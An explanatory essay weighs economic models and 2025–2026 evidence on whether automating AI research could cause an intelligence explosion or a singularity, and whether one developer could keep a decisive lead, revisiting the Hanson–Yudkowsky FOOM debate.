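In the basic equation, any quantity with *r* above 1 becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. He also argues that a singularity is harder to reach in theory than the equation suggests.

This is partly because the equation allows only certain patterns of growth. If the yearly gain is *A* times the logarithm of *A*, growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity. The earlier column of doublings that took 60, 30, 20 and 15 years behaves in much the same way. Growth could follow this pattern if each artificial researcher became slightly more productive as their number rose.

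Ord's main reason is that each round of the loop takes time. Developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. If every round takes six months, only ten rounds fit into five years, and ten finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Suppose a system's ability starts at 2 and squares in every round, to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but its ability is finite on any given date.

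A singularity is possible only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that their total length is finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Artificial researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. When rounds do shrink fast enough, the size of the gain from each hardly matters, since even adding the same amount every time leads to infinity within a finite time.

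Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and improving the main stage of an AI model's training takes months. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better, so those gains would soon run out. He thinks growth in a plausible explosion would start at a human pace, speed up as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

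Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It measures how much further improvement each improvement produces, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's terms, it is roughly λ divided by β. If the number is 1.5 and each development cycle takes six months, the effects of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers join. As a field approaches its limits, the number drops below 1 and the acceleration ends.

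These limits still allow very fast growth. Ord notes that a tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade of progress every year, even if *r* stayed below 1. The limits matter more for the claim that a small project could overtake the world within weeks. If a round takes three months, the project cannot finish one in that time. It would have to rely on much shorter rounds, such as changes to the software around a model, and keep finding large gains from them.

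A singularity would also be hard to recognise as it approached. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is super-exponential, but output would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of points each year on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially.

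### Loops that run through many fields

A technology may depend on other fields that are improving at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research fields, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Suppose that, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software and 0.4% in chip design, and a 1% improvement in chip design leads to a further 0.7% in chip design and 0.4% in software. Progress in either field alone would gradually die out, because each round would bring only 0.7 times as much as the last. When both fields improve together, each also gains from the other, so each round brings 1.1 times as much progress as the last and growth speeds up.

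Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, which assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

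The six-year figure assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it excludes the time needed to get there. By Ord's argument, a real economy could reach a singularity only if the time for each round of improvement shrank towards zero, but new laboratories and chip factories take years to build.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating production has a more certain effect on growth than automating research alone. If robots can do all the work of making robots, and each builds one more a year, their number doubles every year without any new ideas. If better technology then lets each robot build two a year, their number triples every year. As long as the technology keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.

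Land and other natural resources could limit this, because robots cannot make more of them. If the owners of such resources receive a fixed 5% of income, growth stops accelerating and settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. With technological progress of 1% a year, output would grow by about 20% a year, compared with the roughly 1.5% that the same progress would produce today, and would double in under four years. Growth would speed up more than it did in the industrial revolution, even without a singularity.

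Forethought also thinks wider loops are more likely to accelerate. Its rough guess is that, once AI does all the work, a loop in software alone has about a 50% chance of making AI progress accelerate, and a loop that also includes chip design and chip production has about a 90% chance. But the wider loop would be far harder for one small project to own, because it includes the world's chip factories.

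### When does a loop favour its owner?

The software and chip design example also applies to two rival laboratories. If each 1% improvement at one laboratory leads to a further 0.7% there and 0.4% at its rival, progress speeds up in both, though neither could achieve this alone. If either stops sharing, the loop dies out for both. Burtsev concludes more generally that a research community can pass the threshold while every member remains below it. In such a field, an actor that kept its improvements secret would end the acceleration it hoped to exploit.

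An owner can pull ahead only if the loop's own improvements keep it going. Suppose two actors run identical loops and share nothing, and one starts 10% ahead. The table shows the leader's advantage as the follower grows.

| | At the start | After the follower's fifth doubling | After its eighth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.6% |
| *r* = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *r* = 1.5 | 10% | 84% | The leader is 15 times as large |

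In all three cases, the follower reaches each level the same amount of time after the leader. That delay becomes unimportant if growth slows down but decisive if it speeds up. A loop with *r* above 1 can therefore turn a small head start into a huge lead, even if the follower knows everything the leader knew at the start.

This helps leaders, but a small project is usually not a leader. If the project has a thousandth of the world's computing power, everyone else pools their findings, and both sides start with the same technology, then Jones's equation with a λ of 0.5 has everyone else progressing about 32 times as fast. To keep up, the project would need research about 32 times as productive for the same effort, which is Hanson's far easier route expressed as a higher δ. If λ is 0.3, the project needs only an eightfold advantage, because the larger group wastes more of its effort on duplication.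 But a low λ also makes the loop less likely to accelerate, since λ must exceed β.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay from Forethought, applies the argument about head starts to countries. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% annual growth. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

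Trade complicates this because countries that trade share one larger loop. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest by cutting itself off, as the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. The essay concludes that a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to do this. Even then, they would probably have to accept a temporary loss, since no country can make everything its industries need.

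Copying is a more serious obstacle, and according to the essay, a leader could prevent it only with a large, coordinated effort. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Those sales would make the companies richer, but foreign factories would start making the new products and the country's lead would shrink.

A reader replied that copying would still happen at human speed. If the leading country were progressing 100 times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be out of date. The author answered that foreign engineers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as well as invention. The reader accepted this for rivals with equally good AI but not for rivals who were months behind, so the disagreement was about how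 good the followers' AI would be. A loop benefits everyone if it speeds up copying as much as discovery, but it favours its owner if only the owner has the AI that drives it.

Even an actor with a private loop has to turn better technology into output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. The Forethought essay considers a company that avoids this problem and has the only advanced AI in the world. To outproduce everyone else, the company would also need more factories and machines than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion worth, it would need about nine doublings, or one a month if rivals were nine months behind. The author expected each doubling to take about a year soon after AI matched human abilities, so nine would take about nine years. He later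 thought the company had a better chance, because its AI might have improved far beyond that level before it started to build.

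## Has AI research found an easier route, and can one developer keep it?

AI research has several features of an easier route. Most trials run entirely on computers, better methods help with many kinds of work, and AI systems can help build their successors. But the field has many well-funded competitors. To outgrow them all, a developer would need some large advances, a feedback loop strong enough to extend its lead, and a way to keep rivals from catching up.

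### A few large steps and many small ones

Hanson has long doubted that any single idea about intelligence will matter much. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks predictions from their debate, quotes him saying that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously". He gave new architectures, or basic designs, only a little credit for AI's successes at the time.

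An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined where that gain came from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, which together explained less than a tenfold gain. They relied on published estimates for other innovations, which added less than a further tenfold gain.

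They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as they used more computing power. Extrapolating to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

One new architecture therefore mattered far more than Hanson expected, but only because hardware also improved so much. The architecture did not give its inventors a lasting lead. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, was using it by 2018. The gain also came gradually, as developers became able to afford larger models.

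Methods like this do little for a small project. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A project that secretly discovered such a method would gain almost nothing until it could pay for very large runs.

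Another large step came in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. That score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years, and the change came at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. A new method can therefore speed up progress sharply, even when AI does little of the research.

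### How much of the progress comes from better methods?

Epoch AI separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers by comparing how much computing power different models needed to reach the same score. Anson Ho and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. By that estimate, a model that takes 600 chips to train this year would take 100 next year.

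The AI company Anthropic has since given reasons to think that methods matter even more than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used at most about five times as much computing power as GPT-4, and they are far more capable.

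Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training runs have typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates credited too much of the improvement to hardware and too little to methods. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which methods work.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the recent gains came in a few large steps or many small ones, because the leading companies no longer publish most of their methods. Some known gains came from simple, one-time corrections, such as removing duplicate text from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would fit Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

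### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in AI capability must help AI researchers for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Progress speeds up only if those 4.5 points more than double researchers' productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

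They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

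Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also depends on experiments that faster coding doesn't replace. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

But the gain per point is probably rising. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over the whole period could also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

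The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers' estimates of that speed vary widely. The next table shows the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives for the sixfold figure and for several estimates they cite, with everything else unchanged. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
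|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Pretraining, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| Models' scores on many tests | 6 times | 9% |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

The sixfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 9%, so the loop might already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If it too grew sixfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

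Tadepalli also finds that the speed of efficiency gains matters most. In the fifth of his simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, progress never kept accelerating, while in the fastest fifth it did so 85% of the time.

### What if AI did all the research?

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure is for people working with AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI could do the whole job. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, progress would keep accelerating after full automation, even on a fixed stock of chips. They think AI systems could then produce far better successors within months.

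*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It relies on estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in software efficiency. Progress accelerates if that figure is above one. If returns stayed that high and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

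Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. Their argument is the best current case for Yudkowsky's side, though it assumes a company with an enormous stock of chips rather than a small project.

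Experiments could still limit the pace. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence points against an explosion on fixed hardware if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. A full training run can also take three months or more, though developers can keep improving an existing model between runs.

Davidson accepts that an explosion is less likely if new algorithms need ever larger computers to be useful, because a fixed stock of chips would then stop the gains from better algorithms. He thinks this effect is small, because he guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, when their computers have hardly grown. Their figures would then include little of the benefit of extra computing power, whereas a comparison over ten years would include much more of it.

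Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then slow as the parts AI can improve approach their limits.

### Are the laboratories speeding up?

The leading laboratories say AI now helps with most of their work. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and development of research ideas. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI.

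Neither statement shows that progress has sped up. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress stays at its old pace, because ideas are getting harder to find.

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that work once took 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, they would do the rest only about 1.35 times as fast, though by Amdahl's law the gain grows quickly as the share rises.

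METR studied Anthropic directly and concluded that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in the company's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share was below 50%. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. In the model he uses, doubling research labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast.

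Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). This spending also covers serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to research. That share matters to whether one developer can keep a lead, because rivals can also buy chips but may not have equally good AI researchers.

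### How long does a lead last?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it.

| Open-weight model | Days behind the best closed models at release |
|---|---|
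| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The new reasoning method stayed exclusive for 130 days, from OpenAI's preview of its first reasoning model to DeepSeek's release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delays in the table vary but show no sign of growing steadily.

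Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag the best closed models by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, a lead of less than one doubling.

More computing power can make up for a lag this short. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer three months behind needs about 1.6 times as many chips to train an equally good model. If efficiency improved ten times as fast, that developer would need nearly a hundred times as many, more than almost any rival could buy. The short lag is therefore good evidence against a lone winner at today's pace, but much weaker evidence about an explosion.

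Raschka's comparison also covers only models that the public can use. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Open developers may therefore be further behind Anthropic than Raschka's figures suggest, though they may have unreleased models too.

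Outsiders know less about the gaps between the leading laboratories. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November 2026, according to 机器之心, so Anthropic's private models don't show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

### What can a developer keep secret?

Copying a known training recipe costs much less than finding it. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months and cost roughly $140 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Many companies and governments could afford that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. A rival that learned the recipe could avoid most of the cost of those experiments.

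Developers therefore have good reason to hide what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Secrecy has not stopped rivals from catching up within months. They hire one another's staff, study one another's products and have similar ideas. They can also train a model on the output of a leader's model, but only while the leader offers that model to the public. A developer that kept its best models private would prevent this, but would give up the revenue from selling access to them.

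### Revenue and the rest of the world

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, the company had reported just over $5 billion. Its revenue therefore doubled about every three months, much faster than Illumina's did while DNA sequencing costs were falling.

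World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $65 billion is about 0.05% of it. This overstates Anthropic's share of output, because the company pays much of its revenue to suppliers of computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

Even counting all of its revenue, Anthropic would need to double about eleven times relative to the rest of the world to match everyone else combined. That would take about three years at the past year's pace, or about seven at threefold growth a year, which Cunningham and colleagues give as typical for AI companies. Hanson's warning about booms in one part of an economy applies here, because customers cannot keep multiplying their spending on AI unless it also makes them much richer, and then the rest of the economy grows too.

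Competition may slow the growth sooner. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on one index, at 30% of the price. So far, Anthropic has still earned a great deal from being a few months ahead, but it has done so by selling its models to people who use them to improve their own work.

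### How the debate's forecasts have done

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, reviews the smaller predictions each man made and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. The last row of the table adds evidence from 2026.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who has been closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a huge database of hand-entered facts lead to AI? | It was promising | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
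| Which would come first, AI or brain emulations? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they learn? | Yes, as designs became standard | Probably not | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson up to about 2020; less clear since |

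The two questions about sharing bear most directly on whether one developer could outgrow the rest. Nearly all leading language models use versions of the transformer, so an improvement to it can help all of them. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to differ so much that a better method in one would be hard to use in another.

The verdict on computing power is less secure than when the essay appeared. Kaplan's account of recent progress supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms, but developers have needed vast numbers of chips to find and use those algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Even at a generous 100 billion operations a second, that computer would take about 30 million years to train a model that needs 10^26 operations. Running a mind takes much less computing than training one, so his guess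 could still be right, but nobody has developed a frontier model on home computers.

Hanson's forecast of when AI would arrive has done much worse. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He thought the AI boom at the time resembled earlier ones, when demonstrations had also impressed people. Seven years later, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues think AI could fully automate AI research within a few years.

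He had reasoned that if the field had taken many decades to get halfway, it was unlikely to cover the rest in five years. That holds if research continues at a steady pace, but the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At a fourfold rate, developers use as much computing power in the latest six months as in all the years before. The second half can then take much less time than the first, even if it consists of many small steps.

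Hanson's views on timing and concentration both rest on his belief that progress comes mostly in small pieces. AI arrived much sooner than he expected, which weakens his case somewhat because one of the larger pieces, the transformer, mattered so much. But this doesn't show that he was wrong about concentration, and several companies have advanced together, with others a few months behind. Yudkowsky's central prediction was about what happens once AI can do the work of improving itself, and the laboratories have not yet reached that point.
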